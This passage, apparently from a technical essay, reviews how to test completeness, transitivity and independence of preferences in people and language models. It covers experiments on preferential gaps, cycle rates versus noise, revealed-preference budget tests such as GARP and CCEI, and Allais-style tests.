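The two experiments also produced different results for simple gambles. When Cettolin and Riedl offered a lottery against a sure payment, only 10% of participants repeatedly let the random device choose, but most of Agranov and Ortoleva's participants randomised. One difference is that Cettolin and Riedl offered a box labelled "indifferent", while Agranov and Ortoleva offered an eleven-point scale. A scale may encourage people to choose its middle points, and people who are undecided but not indifferent may avoid a box labelled "indifferent". The share of people who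 appear to have gaps depends heavily on how the experimenter asks.

Nielsen and Rigotti let people report indifference and not knowing as separate answers. Their 639 participants compared bets on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. They could rank either bet higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know". To reward honest answers, an algorithm estimated each person's tastes and used the estimate to choose a bet for them in a question they hadn't seen. The algorithm ignored every "I don't know", so participants had a reason to give that answer when a guess would have misled it.

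Thirty-nine percent of participants said they didn't know at least once, but in only 2–3% of comparisons. This answer was nearly as common among people who were certain of their beliefs (36% gave it at least once) as among people who weren't (43%). It was also about as common when Nielsen and Rigotti told participants the exact probability. So the gaps seem to come mainly from imprecise tastes. When the same people had to choose, they broke transitivity far more often, and their earlier answers of "the same" or "I don't know" could account for about a third of those violations.

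Nielsen and Rigotti also found that 95% of participants stated a strict preference in one part of the experiment and reversed it in the other. They treat this as indirect evidence of incompleteness, and the reversals were most common in the questions where other people said they didn't know. But the moody student would also reverse some choices, as would anyone who makes mistakes on hard questions. The 39% is better evidence, though it depends on participants trusting an algorithm whose workings they mostly hadn't seen, and Halevy and colleagues object that participants had no way to teach it that they would like to randomise.

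### Separating gaps from hedging

Halevy and colleagues designed their experiment to rule out hedging. In each of 12 rounds, 218 students bet on which of two shapes was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. Everyone prefers the money to nothing, so tastes hardly matter, and any gap has to come from imprecise beliefs. For each shape, the student also compared the bet with lotteries that offered a known chance of the same prize. A student who gave a range of 45% to 55% for the left shape would get the bet if the lottery's chance was below 45%, the lottery if its chance was above 55%, and a coin toss between the two if it was in the range.

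Suppose a student gives the range 45% to 55% for both shapes. If their preferences are complete and they choose the coin toss between the left bet and a 55% lottery, they must like the toss at least as much as the lottery alone, and likewise for the right bet. People who hedge have convex preferences, which means that if two options are each at least as good as a third, so is any mixture of the two. An even mixture of the two coin tosses should therefore be at least as good as the 55% lottery. But one of the shapes is larger, so betting on each half of the time wins exactly 50% of the time, and the mixture wins with probability ½ × 50% + ½ × 55% = 52.5%. Anyone who wants the prize prefers a 55% chance to a 52.5% chance, so these answers don't fit complete, convex preferences. They make sense if the student chose the coin toss because they couldn't rank the bet and the lottery.

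The students' answers fitted expected utility theory in just over half of all rounds. They gave a range for at least one shape in 41% of rounds, and in 43% of those their answers broke the rules for complete and convex preferences. Indifference could explain 32% of the rounds in which students chose to randomise between the two bets, and hedging could explain another 38%. Halevy and colleagues count the remaining 30%, which fitted neither explanation, as a lower bound on incompleteness, because someone with a gap can also give answers that happen to look complete.

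This is also some evidence against the shared-error explanation, because a person whose tastes or beliefs fluctuate still has a favourite at the moment of choice, and so has no reason to ask for a coin toss. Confusion about the rules alone doesn't explain the inconsistency, since students who did well on a quiz about the rules were inconsistent nearly as often as the rest. This interpretation assumes that students treated each question separately.

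One comparison shows both indifference and gaps. Students saw a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with nearly the same areas as the squares. They bet correctly about equally often, 58% of the time for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. But half gave exactly 50% for both bets on the squares, as an indifferent person would, while only 18% did so for the rectangles. More than half gave a range for at least one of the rectangles, compared with 32% for the squares. Recording only the bets would not have revealed this difference. Comparing rectangles takes two lengths instead of the one needed for squares, so gaps may be more common where an agent has to weigh several attributes against each other.

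### Local and global gaps

A gap is local if a large enough change closes it. For example, Thornley has no preference between pistachio and mint, with or without chocolate chips, but would prefer pistachio if someone put raisins in the mint. A gap is global if no change closes it. Someone who has made conflicting promises to two friends may have no preference about which to keep, and may still have none after one friend offers £1 million.

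The gaps Agranov and Ortoleva measured were local, ending on average at $11.90. Cettolin and Riedl could hardly have found a global gap, because their first and last questions compared urn B with a certain loss and a certain win, and they excluded anyone who didn't choose the better option. Thornley sees no reason to think gaps have a maximum size, but these experiments found no unlimited gap.

The distinction matters for AI because Thornley's shutdown proposal requires global gaps between courses of action of different lengths. No finite test can prove that a gap is global, since an untested sweetener might close it. But a tester can cover a wide range by repeatedly doubling the sweetener, as twenty doublings turn £1 into about £1 million. If an agent's choices stay split throughout, and it reliably takes the larger sum when the options are otherwise the same, any sweetener that would close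 the gap is probably too large to matter in most uses.

### Two proxies used on language models

Studies of language models have mostly used simpler measures of completeness. Mazeika and colleagues measure decisiveness, which is how far a model's choice rates are from 50–50, and treat larger models' greater decisiveness as a sign that their preferences are more complete. A perfectly decisive model would have no gaps among the options tested, but below that level, decisiveness doesn't distinguish gaps from ties. Suppose one model is undecided on 20% of pairs, and any sweetener is enough to settle each of them. Another model is undecided on only 5% of pairs, but no small sweetener settles any of them. The second model is more decisive, but only the first has complete preferences.

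Decisiveness can also rise for reasons unrelated to completeness, such as a lower temperature or a list of outcomes that differ more widely in value.

*Sparks of Rationality* uses the other proxy, which is whether the model gives a definite answer. This is weaker still, because agents with gaps also give definite answers when forced to choose. All of Nielsen and Rigotti's participants would have passed this test in the forced-choice part of the experiment, including the 39% who reported gaps. A model that answers "A" or "B" every time shows that it can follow the instructions. A model that declines to answer may have a gap, but its developers may also have trained it to avoid certain topics.

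GPT-4o's choice between $3,000 and a car, where it answered "A" in both orders, would be a good one to test properly. A tester could first check that the model reliably prefers $3,010 to $3,000, and then offer $3,010, $3,100, $3,500 and so on against the car. If an extra $10 makes it take the money in both orders, it was close to indifferent. If it still answers "A" in both orders at $3,500, either its preferences have a gap of at least $500 or the same source of error affects its choices at both sums. The tester could then add an "I don't know" answer that uses up a little of a budget the model is trying to spend well, and see whether the model chooses it.

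## Transitivity and the difference between a cycle and noise

Transitivity is a stronger condition than acyclicity, which rules out only loops of strict preference. The two conditions are equivalent only when the agent strictly prefers one option in every pair.

Suppose a student prefers law to teaching and teaching to music, but has a preferential gap between law and music. These preferences don't form a loop, because the student doesn't prefer music to law. They still violate transitivity, which requires the student to like law at least as much as music. Other gaps are consistent with transitivity, such as when the student prefers law with an extra £100 to law alone but can't rank music against either.

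The student in the first case is hard to exploit. Starting with music, the student might pay to switch to teaching and again to switch to law. To complete the money pump, someone would have to get the student to swap law for music, but the student doesn't prefer music to law. Gustafsson concluded in 2016 that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences can be incomplete.

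If a tester forces this student to choose between law and music, and the student tosses a coin, the three answers will form a cycle half the time. A cycle in the answers can therefore come from cyclic preferences, but also from a missing preference, a mistake or a change of mind.

### What a raw cycle rate can show

In the simplest test, an agent chooses between the options in each pair from a set of three. Three choices with two possible answers each give eight patterns. Six of them fit a ranking and the other two form cycles, so an agent that answers at random produces a cycle 25% of the time.

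Now take an agent that ranks the options X, Y, Z and makes an error on each choice with probability e, independently of the others. It produces one of the cycles if it errs only on X against Z, which has probability e(1−e)². It produces the other if it gets that choice right and errs on the other two, which has probability e²(1−e). The total is

e(1−e)² + e²(1−e) = e(1−e).

With an error rate of 10%, a perfectly transitive agent gives cyclic answers 9% of the time. An agent with cyclic preferences and the same error rate gives cyclic answers 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73% of the time.

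A low cycle rate can have several causes. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates for language models that compared long answers to the same question: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Under the formula, these correspond to error rates of about 5%, 14% and 19%. But GPT-4o would also produce its rate if it answered at random in a fifth of the triads and perfectly in the rest, or if it had real loops in about one triad in twenty. The cycle rates that Mazeika and colleagues report need the same baseline.

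The order of the options also affects whether a cycle appears. If the tester asks "X or Y?", "Y or Z?" and "Z or X?", an agent that always picks the first option produces a cycle every time, but it never does if the last question is "X or Z?" instead.

Counting cycles in longer lists is even less reliable. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober imagine an agent that prefers larger numbers among the integers from 0 to 101, with one exception. Its choices contain one cycle if the exception is that it prefers 0 to 2, but a hundred if the exception is that it prefers 0 to 101.

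Asking every question twice helps show whether cycles come from random error. An agent with error rate e contradicts itself on a repeated question with probability 2e(1−e), which is twice its cycle rate. At a 10% error rate, it contradicts itself 18% of the time and gives cyclic answers 9% of the time. The student who tosses a coin between law and music contradicts themselves on a sixth of repeated questions but gives cyclic answers half the time. Such a high ratio of cycles to contradictions is evidence against independent errors that are equally likely on every question, though it doesn't distinguish a gap from a loop.

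### Transitivity for choices that vary

Psychologists have also restated transitivity as a condition on choice rates. Let P(x,y) be the probability that an agent chooses x over y. The table lists four versions of the condition and, for two examples, the lowest rate at which an agent can choose coffee over water and still satisfy each version. In the first example, the agent chooses coffee over tea 90% of the time and tea over water 80% of the time. In the second, both rates are 60%.

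| Condition | P(x,z) must be at least | 90% and 80% | 60% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | ½ | 50% | 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | the smaller of P(x,y) and P(y,z) | 80% | 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | the larger of P(x,y) and P(y,z) | 90% | 60% |
| Triangle inequality | P(x,y) + P(y,z) − 1 | 70% | 20% |

The first three conditions apply only when P(x,y) and P(y,z) are both at least ½.

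In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to produce violations of the weak condition. He used five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. From each gamble to the next, the prize fell by 25 cents and the probability of winning rose by 1/24. Participants saw the probabilities only as slices of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better odds when comparing the first and last.

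Eighteen Harvard students came to a preliminary session, and Tversky invited back the eight whose choices suggested this pattern. Each then made every comparison 20 times over five weeks. One of them chose the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between gambles with neighbouring prizes, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. Another participant described following almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind, but didn't think it would lead to intransitive choices.

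Regenwetter and colleagues object that violating the weak condition doesn't require intransitive preferences. Their example is an academic who always meets a student at whichever of three places is closest to that day's lecture. Ranked by distance, the places are A, B, C from one lecture hall, B, C, A from another, and C, A, B from the third. If she uses each hall equally often, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Her ranking is transitive every day, but her choices form a cycle when combined across days, just as the company board's votes do when combined across members.

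If someone switches between rankings, the frequencies of their choices still have to satisfy the triangle inequality. If the academic ranks A above B on 90% of days and B above C on 90% of days, she does both on at least 80% of days, and on those days she also ranks A above C. Choosing A over C only 70% of the time would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but switching between rankings could not produce that result.

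When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data, six participants violated the inequality, but only one significantly. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Of the 54 sets of choices, two violated the inequality significantly, and both came from the same student. Those two sets contained 29 and 46 cycles out of a possible 100. The other 52 contained between 0 and 55, so the number of cycles hardly predicted which students had violated the inequality. *Risky decision making* lists two more attempts that failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern.

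These results are good evidence that Tversky's gambles don't reliably produce intransitive preferences. They are weaker evidence that people's preferences are transitive, because an agent that tosses a coin for every choice satisfies all four conditions in the table.

### Evidence for real cycles in people

Other gambles may be more likely to produce cycles. Suppose lottery X pays $2, $4 or $9 with equal probability, Y pays $1, $6 or $8, and Z pays $3, $5 or $7. X has a 5/9 chance of paying more than Y, as does Y against Z, and Z against X. Anyone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries this way and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choice, even after they considered explanations based on transitive preferences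 and noise.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to separate errors from preferences. People decide more slowly and make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so errors tend to be slow. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore infer a preference for x over y only if, for every time limit t, the person chose x within that limit at least as often as y:

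P(x,y) · F(t | x chosen) ≥ P(y,x) · F(t | y chosen),

where F is the share of those choices that took no longer than t. The preference is strict if the inequality is strict for some t.

They applied this to two earlier experiments on choices between lotteries, with 60 and 30 participants. On average, participants violated weak stochastic transitivity in 21% of possible cycles in the first experiment and 15% in the second. The method confirmed 19% and 40% of those violations as real, respectively, and left the rest undecided. The most common real cycles resembled Tversky's. People repeatedly gave up a little money for slightly better odds, then accepted much worse odds for a lot more money, which returned them to the lottery they started with.

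This is stronger evidence than a count of cycles, and it also applies to people who switch between rankings. But it assumes that people answer faster when their preference at that moment is stronger, and that their errors average to zero.

### Cycles in language models

Response times don't help much when a language model answers in a single token, because it does about the same amount of computation for every answer. But a tester can often read the probability of each answer directly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule for sampling a single token is exactly the logit random utility model, though the utilities can change from one question to the next. The economic choices in this study were highly transitive.

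Results for moral choices have been more mixed. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, showed five models pairs of short stories and asked which was morally worse. Each story violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty or fairness. The study used six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. In 36 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more probable answer on every pair. Only eight sets fitted a single ranking when the model had to follow it with at least 90% probability, and only 13 fitted a mixture of rankings.

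Thirty-six passes out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of answers fit a ranking, so a model that settled each pair by a coin toss would pass about once in 416 attempts. The models' choices therefore had a lot of structure, but much of it depended on the order of presentation. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

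Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets. For four of the five models, the averages fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. This included Gemini, even though none of its 12 separate sets had fitted a mixture. Averaging can hide violations as well as create cycles, as it did with the academic's meeting places. Averaging over the two orders of the options is easier to defend than averaging over different stories, because it cancels any tendency to pick the first option. Wasson and colleagues did both at once, so their result doesn't separate the two effects. They also had the models answer without reasoning first, which may have made the answers less consistent.

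*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests whether a single noisy ranking could explain the cycles. Seven open-weight models compared every pair of items within lists of 50, in four wordings and both orders. They judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. Violations of strong stochastic transitivity were larger than a single ranking with equal noise on every item would produce, even within one wording and order.

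Chawla and colleagues conclude that no random utility model with independent noise can explain this, but their test assumes equal noise. The Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues use lets the noise differ between options. Suppose coffee, tea and water have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and variances of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.98. The model then predicts that coffee is chosen over tea 99% of the time, tea over water 69% and coffee over water 84%. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 99%. But Chawla and colleagues also found cycles in the majority choices, which unequal noise of this kind can't produce. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

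Their own explanation is that a model switches between rankings. The probability of choosing i over j is then

Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ))],

where πₖ is the probability of using ranking k, αₖ is the chance of a coin toss, and θᵢₖ is the score of item i in that ranking. This often predicted held-out choices better than one ranking did. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, one ranking was enough, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of almost five for the runaway car.

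Chawla and colleagues suggest that the rankings reflect several value systems that models absorb from human text, but a good fit to several rankings doesn't show that a model has several sets of values. It also took almost five rankings to fit OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of US city populations, where only one order is correct. The extra rankings in that task presumably describe systematic mistakes.

### Estimating preferences and errors together

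Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate what a model wants and how it makes mistakes at the same time. For a single choice between two options, their model reduces to

P(x,y) = ε/2 + (1 − ε) / (1 + e^−β(u(x) − u(y))),

where ε is the chance of a lapse, in which the agent picks at random, and β is its precision. Low precision mostly affects close choices, while lapses affect easy and hard ones equally. An agent with a 10% lapse rate will take £100 over £1 only 95% of the time. By varying the stakes and repeating questions, a tester can estimate the two separately.

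Abels and colleagues had three language models play three games in which players contribute to a common good or share a resource. A player who contributes little may be selfish, ignore later rounds or just repeat its last move, so modeling play in these games requires extra parameters. They used 500 scenarios per game and repeated 100 of them ten times. They also gave the models 15 tests of social and environmental preferences, ten established and five newly designed.

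In those tests, all three models valued their partner's payoff about as much as their own, but in the games they gave it almost no weight, even after Abels and colleagues allowed for errors. The test answers were therefore a poor guide to how the models would play. The models weren't simply erratic, though, because estimates from one game did help to predict choices in the others.

This method can't detect intransitive preferences, because it assumes a utility function from the start. An agent whose preferences form a cycle would look like one with low precision. Testing transitivity would require comparing the method's fit with that of a model that allows cycles.

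### Contradictions between budgets

Triad tests count contradictions, but purchases also let a tester measure how much they cost. The shopper in the earlier example spent £10 on two apples and four pears when apples cost £1 and pears £2, and £10 on four apples and two pears when the prices had swapped. Each time, the other basket would have cost £8.

In economics, a shopper reveals a preference for basket x over basket y by buying x when y costs no more. Such preferences can form chains, from x to y to z. Under the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), a shopper who reveals a preference for x over y, directly or through a chain, never buys y when x is strictly cheaper. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes a violation as a revealed preference cycle in which at least one preference is strict.

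Afriat's theorem connects GARP to utility. It says that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if one can give each purchase t a utility uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ),

where pₜ · x is the cost of basket x at the prices of purchase t. For the shopper, the second basket was £2 cheaper in the first week, so u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁. The first was £2 cheaper in the second week, so u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both numbers are positive. No utility function that increases with the amount of fruit fits these purchases.

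The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious the violation is. The tester counts a rejected basket as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The CCEI is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. Each rejected basket cost £8 when the shopper spent £10, so neither counts as affordable once e falls below 0.8, and the CCEI is 0.8. A shopper with no contradictions scores 1.

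The money-pump index measures the money at stake instead. For purchases that form a loop, it is

Σ pₖ · (xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ · xₖ,

where the basket after the last one is the first. The shopper could have bought the same fruit for £16 instead of £20 by buying the two baskets in the opposite order, so the index is 4/20, or 20%.

The two measures can differ a lot, because the CCEI depends only on the purchase in a loop where the rejected basket would have saved the smallest share of the budget. If the rejected basket had cost £9.90 in the first week and £8 in the second, the CCEI would be 0.99, although the shopper would have wasted £2.10 out of £20, or 10.5%. If it had cost exactly £10 in the first week, the CCEI would be 1 even though the purchases violate GARP. Andrews proves that this last problem has probability zero if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range and the shopper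 always spends the whole budget. The money-pump index is positive exactly when GARP fails, but it can jump after a tiny change in a purchase, which makes it less suitable than 1 minus the CCEI as a training penalty.

### How many budgets a test needs

A high score means little if a random shopper would also get one. Suppose a shopper in the two-week example picks a random point on each budget line. The first purchase is cheap enough to create a contradiction only if it contains fewer than 3⅓ of a possible ten apples, which has a probability of one third. The same is true of pears in the second week. The random shopper therefore passes GARP 89% of the time. With five purchases at each set of prices, the chance of a violation rises from 1/9 to (1 − (2/3)⁵)², or 75%, and with ten it rises to 97%. Testers can run the same check on any set of budgets by simulating random shoppers.

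The best-known early test on a language model was by Chen and colleagues in 2023. According to Andrews, they had GPT-3.5 divide budgets in four areas: risk, time, social preferences and food. The average CCEI was above 0.997 in every area, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. Andrews accepts that the test was powerful enough for the study's purposes but notes that it used only two goods and fairly few budgets.

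Economists have proved that with two goods, purchases that contain no direct contradiction between any two baskets can't contain a longer cycle either. A test therefore needs at least three goods to find an agent whose choices are consistent on every pair of baskets but form a cycle over three. An agent can also get a perfect CCEI of 1 by following a simple rule, such as always splitting its money equally between the goods, or always spending everything on the first good listed if the tester never changes the order.

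Later budget tests have produced less uniform results. Andrews reports that Seror (2024) extended the method to moral choices and found that models differed. Wen (2025) assigned models expert roles, such as economist or biotechnology expert, and found that this substantially reduced their compliance with GARP. Assigning a role can therefore affect how consistently a model chooses, as well as what it chooses, so a high score without a role may not carry over to a deployed system that has one.

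## Independence in choices between gambles

Completeness and transitivity apply to preferences between any options, even baskets of fruit, but independence applies only to preferences between gambles. It is the reason a coherent agent weighs outcomes by their probabilities. Without it, an agent could have complete and transitive preferences over gambles and still not maximise expected utility.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs independence only for strict preferences. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, uses a stronger version. For all X, Y and Z and every probability p strictly between 0 and 1,

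X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1−p)Z ≽ pY + (1−p)Z.

On this version, mixing both options with Z neither creates nor removes a preference. If an agent is indifferent between X and Y, or has a preferential gap between them, the same is true of the mixtures. It also follows that an agent with complete preferences never likes a coin toss between X and Y more than both of them. So the people in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment who randomised over a wide range of amounts either had preferential gaps or violated independence, unless they were making mistakes.

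### A different condition with a similar name

Some studies of language models test "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which concerns the set of available options rather than the mixing of gambles. It requires that adding a third option leave the relative odds of choosing the first two unchanged. A diner who orders soup twice as often as salad should still do so after the restaurant adds a bad sandwich to the menu.

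*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tests this condition on twelve models. Each model chose between two investments, described by their expected return and standard deviation, and then chose again after a third investment, clearly worse than both, was added. A model scores 1 if the odds between the original two don't change. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. If every question had the average score, the third investment would have changed the odds by a factor of about 15 for Gemma and 1.2 for Llama.

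Part of that difference arises because Gemma's choices are more sensitive to utility. The same study estimates that a given difference in utility moves Gemma's log odds about 38 times as far as Llama's. When this is corrected for, the extra option shifted the difference in utility by the equivalent of roughly 2 percentage points of return for Gemma and 4 for Llama. Llama may therefore have had less stable values than Gemma, despite its better score.

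Neither kind of independence implies the other. An agent that judges each gamble only by its worst result prefers £20 to £10, but is indifferent between a 50% chance of £20 and a 50% chance of £10, because the worst result of both is nothing. This violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom, yet adding a third option would not change the agent's ranking. Conversely, a model could maximise expected utility but make more random errors when it has more options.

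### Allais's common-consequence test

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. In the usual version, people choose between A and B, and then between C and D:

| Option | Chance of nothing | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| D | 90% | 0% | 10% |

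Many people choose A and D, which violates independence. The gambles can be represented as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million under both A and B, and nothing under both C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D. The two choices therefore differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and independence requires the agent to ignore that payoff because it is the same for both options in each choice.

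The algebra makes the same point. Choosing A over B implies

u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.89 u($1m) + 0.01 u($0),

and subtracting 0.89 u($1m) from both sides gives

0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0).

Choosing D over C implies

0.10 u($5m) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m) + 0.89 u($0),

and subtracting 0.89 u($0) gives

0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m).

The two results contradict each other for any values of the three utilities. Caution with money doesn't explain the pattern, because the utilities already include it.

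Regret might explain these choices. Someone who takes B and wins nothing knows that A would have paid $1 million, while someone who takes D and wins nothing would probably have won nothing with C either. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that the choices don't violate independence if an outcome includes what the other option would have paid. Whether a tester finds a violation therefore depends on what the tester counts as an outcome, as with the traveller who may just like round trips.

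The agent might instead have a preferential gap in each pair, in which case taking A and D when it has to choose would not violate Independence. But such an agent would have no reason to take A and D rather than B and C repeatedly.

### The common-ratio test

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran the other classic test in 1979. Their participants chose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. They also chose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, which is the first choice with both probabilities divided by four. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports that 80% took the sure amount in the first choice, but 65% took the chance of 4,000 in the second.

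With u(0) = 0, preferring the sure amount implies u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000). Preferring the larger prize in the second choice implies 0.20 u(4,000) > 0.25 u(3,000). Dividing by 0.25 gives 0.8 u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first inequality, so again no utility function fits both choices.

Random error can produce a weaker form of this pattern. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so an agent with a fixed amount of noise will choose less reliably in the second pair. In the logit model, an agent that takes the sure 3,000 in 80% of trials will take the 25% chance of 3,000 in only 59%. A tester who counts any drop between the two percentages as a violation will therefore wrongly flag an agent that maximises expected utility with random errors.

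Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend a stricter test, which counts a violation only if the majority choice reverses. Errors of this kind can bring 80% down towards 50% but not below it, whereas only 35% of Kahneman and Tversky's participants took the smaller prize in the second choice. In a collection of 143 earlier studies, nearly 80% found the expected drop, but only 41% found a reversal in that direction, and 7% found one in the opposite direction.

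The result also depends on which gambles are used. McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) tried a wider range of amounts and probabilities and found no systematic effect. By the stricter test, 10% of their experiments showed the usual reversal and 10% the opposite one. Echenique and Tserenjigmid then simulated an agent that clearly violates expected utility, because it overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. It reversed its choice in only 383 of 3,645 combinations of amounts and probabilities. In all 383, the sure amount was within 20% of the gamble's average payout. A test that picks gambles at random will therefore consist mostly of choices that can't reveal a violation.

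These percentages describe groups, and a group's majority choices can follow a pattern that no member's choices follow, as the company board showed. Here, though, differences between people aren't enough to produce the effect. If everyone maximises expected utility without error, the people who take the sure 3,000 are the same people who take the 25% chance of it, so the two percentages will match. A mixed group whose members also make errors can produce a reversal, but only if the errors are spread very unevenly. For example, two-thirds of the group might prefer the smaller prize in both pairs, but choose it every time in the first pair and only half the time in the second.

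A reversal can also be a small departure from the axiom. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) finds that a standard psychological model of Kahneman and Tversky's result fits an approximate version of independence that allows the mixing probabilities to be off by 0.02. A tester should therefore count reversals and also measure how far the probabilities have to move before a reversal disappears.

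### A test for many purchases at once

Both classic tests depend on finding the right pair of gambles. Andrews recommends a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito (2015), which applies to any finite set of purchases. The agent divides a budget between tickets that each pay out in only one state of the world, and the tester doesn't have to state any probabilities. The theorem gives an exact condition under which one set of beliefs and one utility function for money explain every purchase.

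Suppose a market trader can buy rain tickets, which pay £10 each if it rains on Saturday, and dry tickets, which pay £10 each if it doesn't. When rain tickets cost £2 and dry tickets cost £1, the trader spends £14 on six rain tickets and two dry ones. When both cost £1, the trader spends a second budget of £7 on four rain tickets and three dry ones.

These purchases pass the budget test from Afriat's theorem. The trader could have afforded the second set of tickets the first time, since it would have cost £11. But the first set would have cost £8 the second time, which was over budget, so there is no contradiction.

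However, the purchases don't fit expected utility if each extra pound is worth no more than the last. The trader will have £40 if it rains with the second purchase and £60 with the first, so another rain ticket should be worth at least as much in the second. The trader will have £30 if it's dry with the second purchase and £20 with the first, so another dry ticket should be worth no more in the second. The value of a rain ticket relative to a dry one should therefore be at least as high in the second purchase as in the first. Yet the first purchase makes sense only if a rain ticket was worth twice as much as a dry one, and the second only if they were worth the same. The conflict remains whatever the trader thinks the chance of rain is.

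The general condition extends this reasoning to longer lists. The tester pairs larger payouts with smaller ones so that each state and each purchase appears equally often on both sides. Beliefs and budgets then cancel out, and the product of the larger payouts' prices must not exceed the product of the smaller payouts' prices. For the trader, the larger payouts are £60 if it rains (first purchase) and £30 if it's dry (second purchase), with prices of £2 and £1. The smaller ones are £40 if it rains and £20 if it's dry, both priced at £1. The products are 2 and 1, so the trader violates the condition.

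The budget test allows the value of money on a rainy Saturday to depend on how much the trader would have had if the day had been dry. Expected utility rules out this dependence, since only one of the two will happen. This restriction is the counterpart of independence when nobody has stated the probabilities.

Andrews also proposes a graded score, which counts a payout as larger only if it is still larger after being multiplied by some factor below 1. The trader scores 2/3, because the violation disappears once the factor is 2/3 or less. The test covers only money and assumes that the agent doesn't seek risk, so an agent that enjoys gambling could fail it and still maximise expected utility. Nobody appears to have run it on a language model yet.

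### Tests that tell a model what to want

*Sparks of Rationality* tests independence on language models directly, but its questions include the instruction "Your goal should be to maximize your monetary gain." In the published example, the model chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The averages are $23.40 and $16.70. A model that follows the instruction will choose the first option, and also $30 over $20 when there is no gamble. Passing the test therefore shows that the model can follow the instruction when the options include probabilities, not that its own preferences satisfy independence.

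Even without the instruction, the example would not catch a model that puts extra weight on certainty. The first option pays at least as much as the second in every case, so someone who makes Allais's choices would also pass. The question can still catch a model that misunderstands percentages.

*Sparks of Rationality* includes the instruction because the test needs to know in advance which of the unmixed lotteries the model prefers. A tester can find that out by asking. Deleting the sentence may not be enough, though, since the study also found that reasoning models tend to maximise average winnings without being told to. A model that does this satisfies independence over money, but it may treat any question about dollars and percentages as an arithmetic exercise. Outcomes without numbers would make that harder. For example:

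1. With no stated goal, check that the model would reliably prefer a town to keep both its library and its swimming pool than to keep only the library, and would prefer that to losing both.
2. Offer the library for certain against a chance of keeping both, with the town losing both otherwise. Adjust the chance until the model takes the certain option in about 80% of trials in each order of presentation.
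3. Divide both probabilities by four and ask 200 more times.
4. Repeat with other outcomes and wordings, and report each one separately.

A model that maximises expected utility with logit errors should choose the library about 59% of the time in step 3. The probability that it would choose the library in fewer than half of the 200 trials is less than 1%. A clear majority for the gamble on keeping both would be the same reversal that Kahneman and Tversky found. A sweetening test on the pair in step 2 would help show whether the model had a preference between those two options.

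### What happens to independence when preferences have gaps

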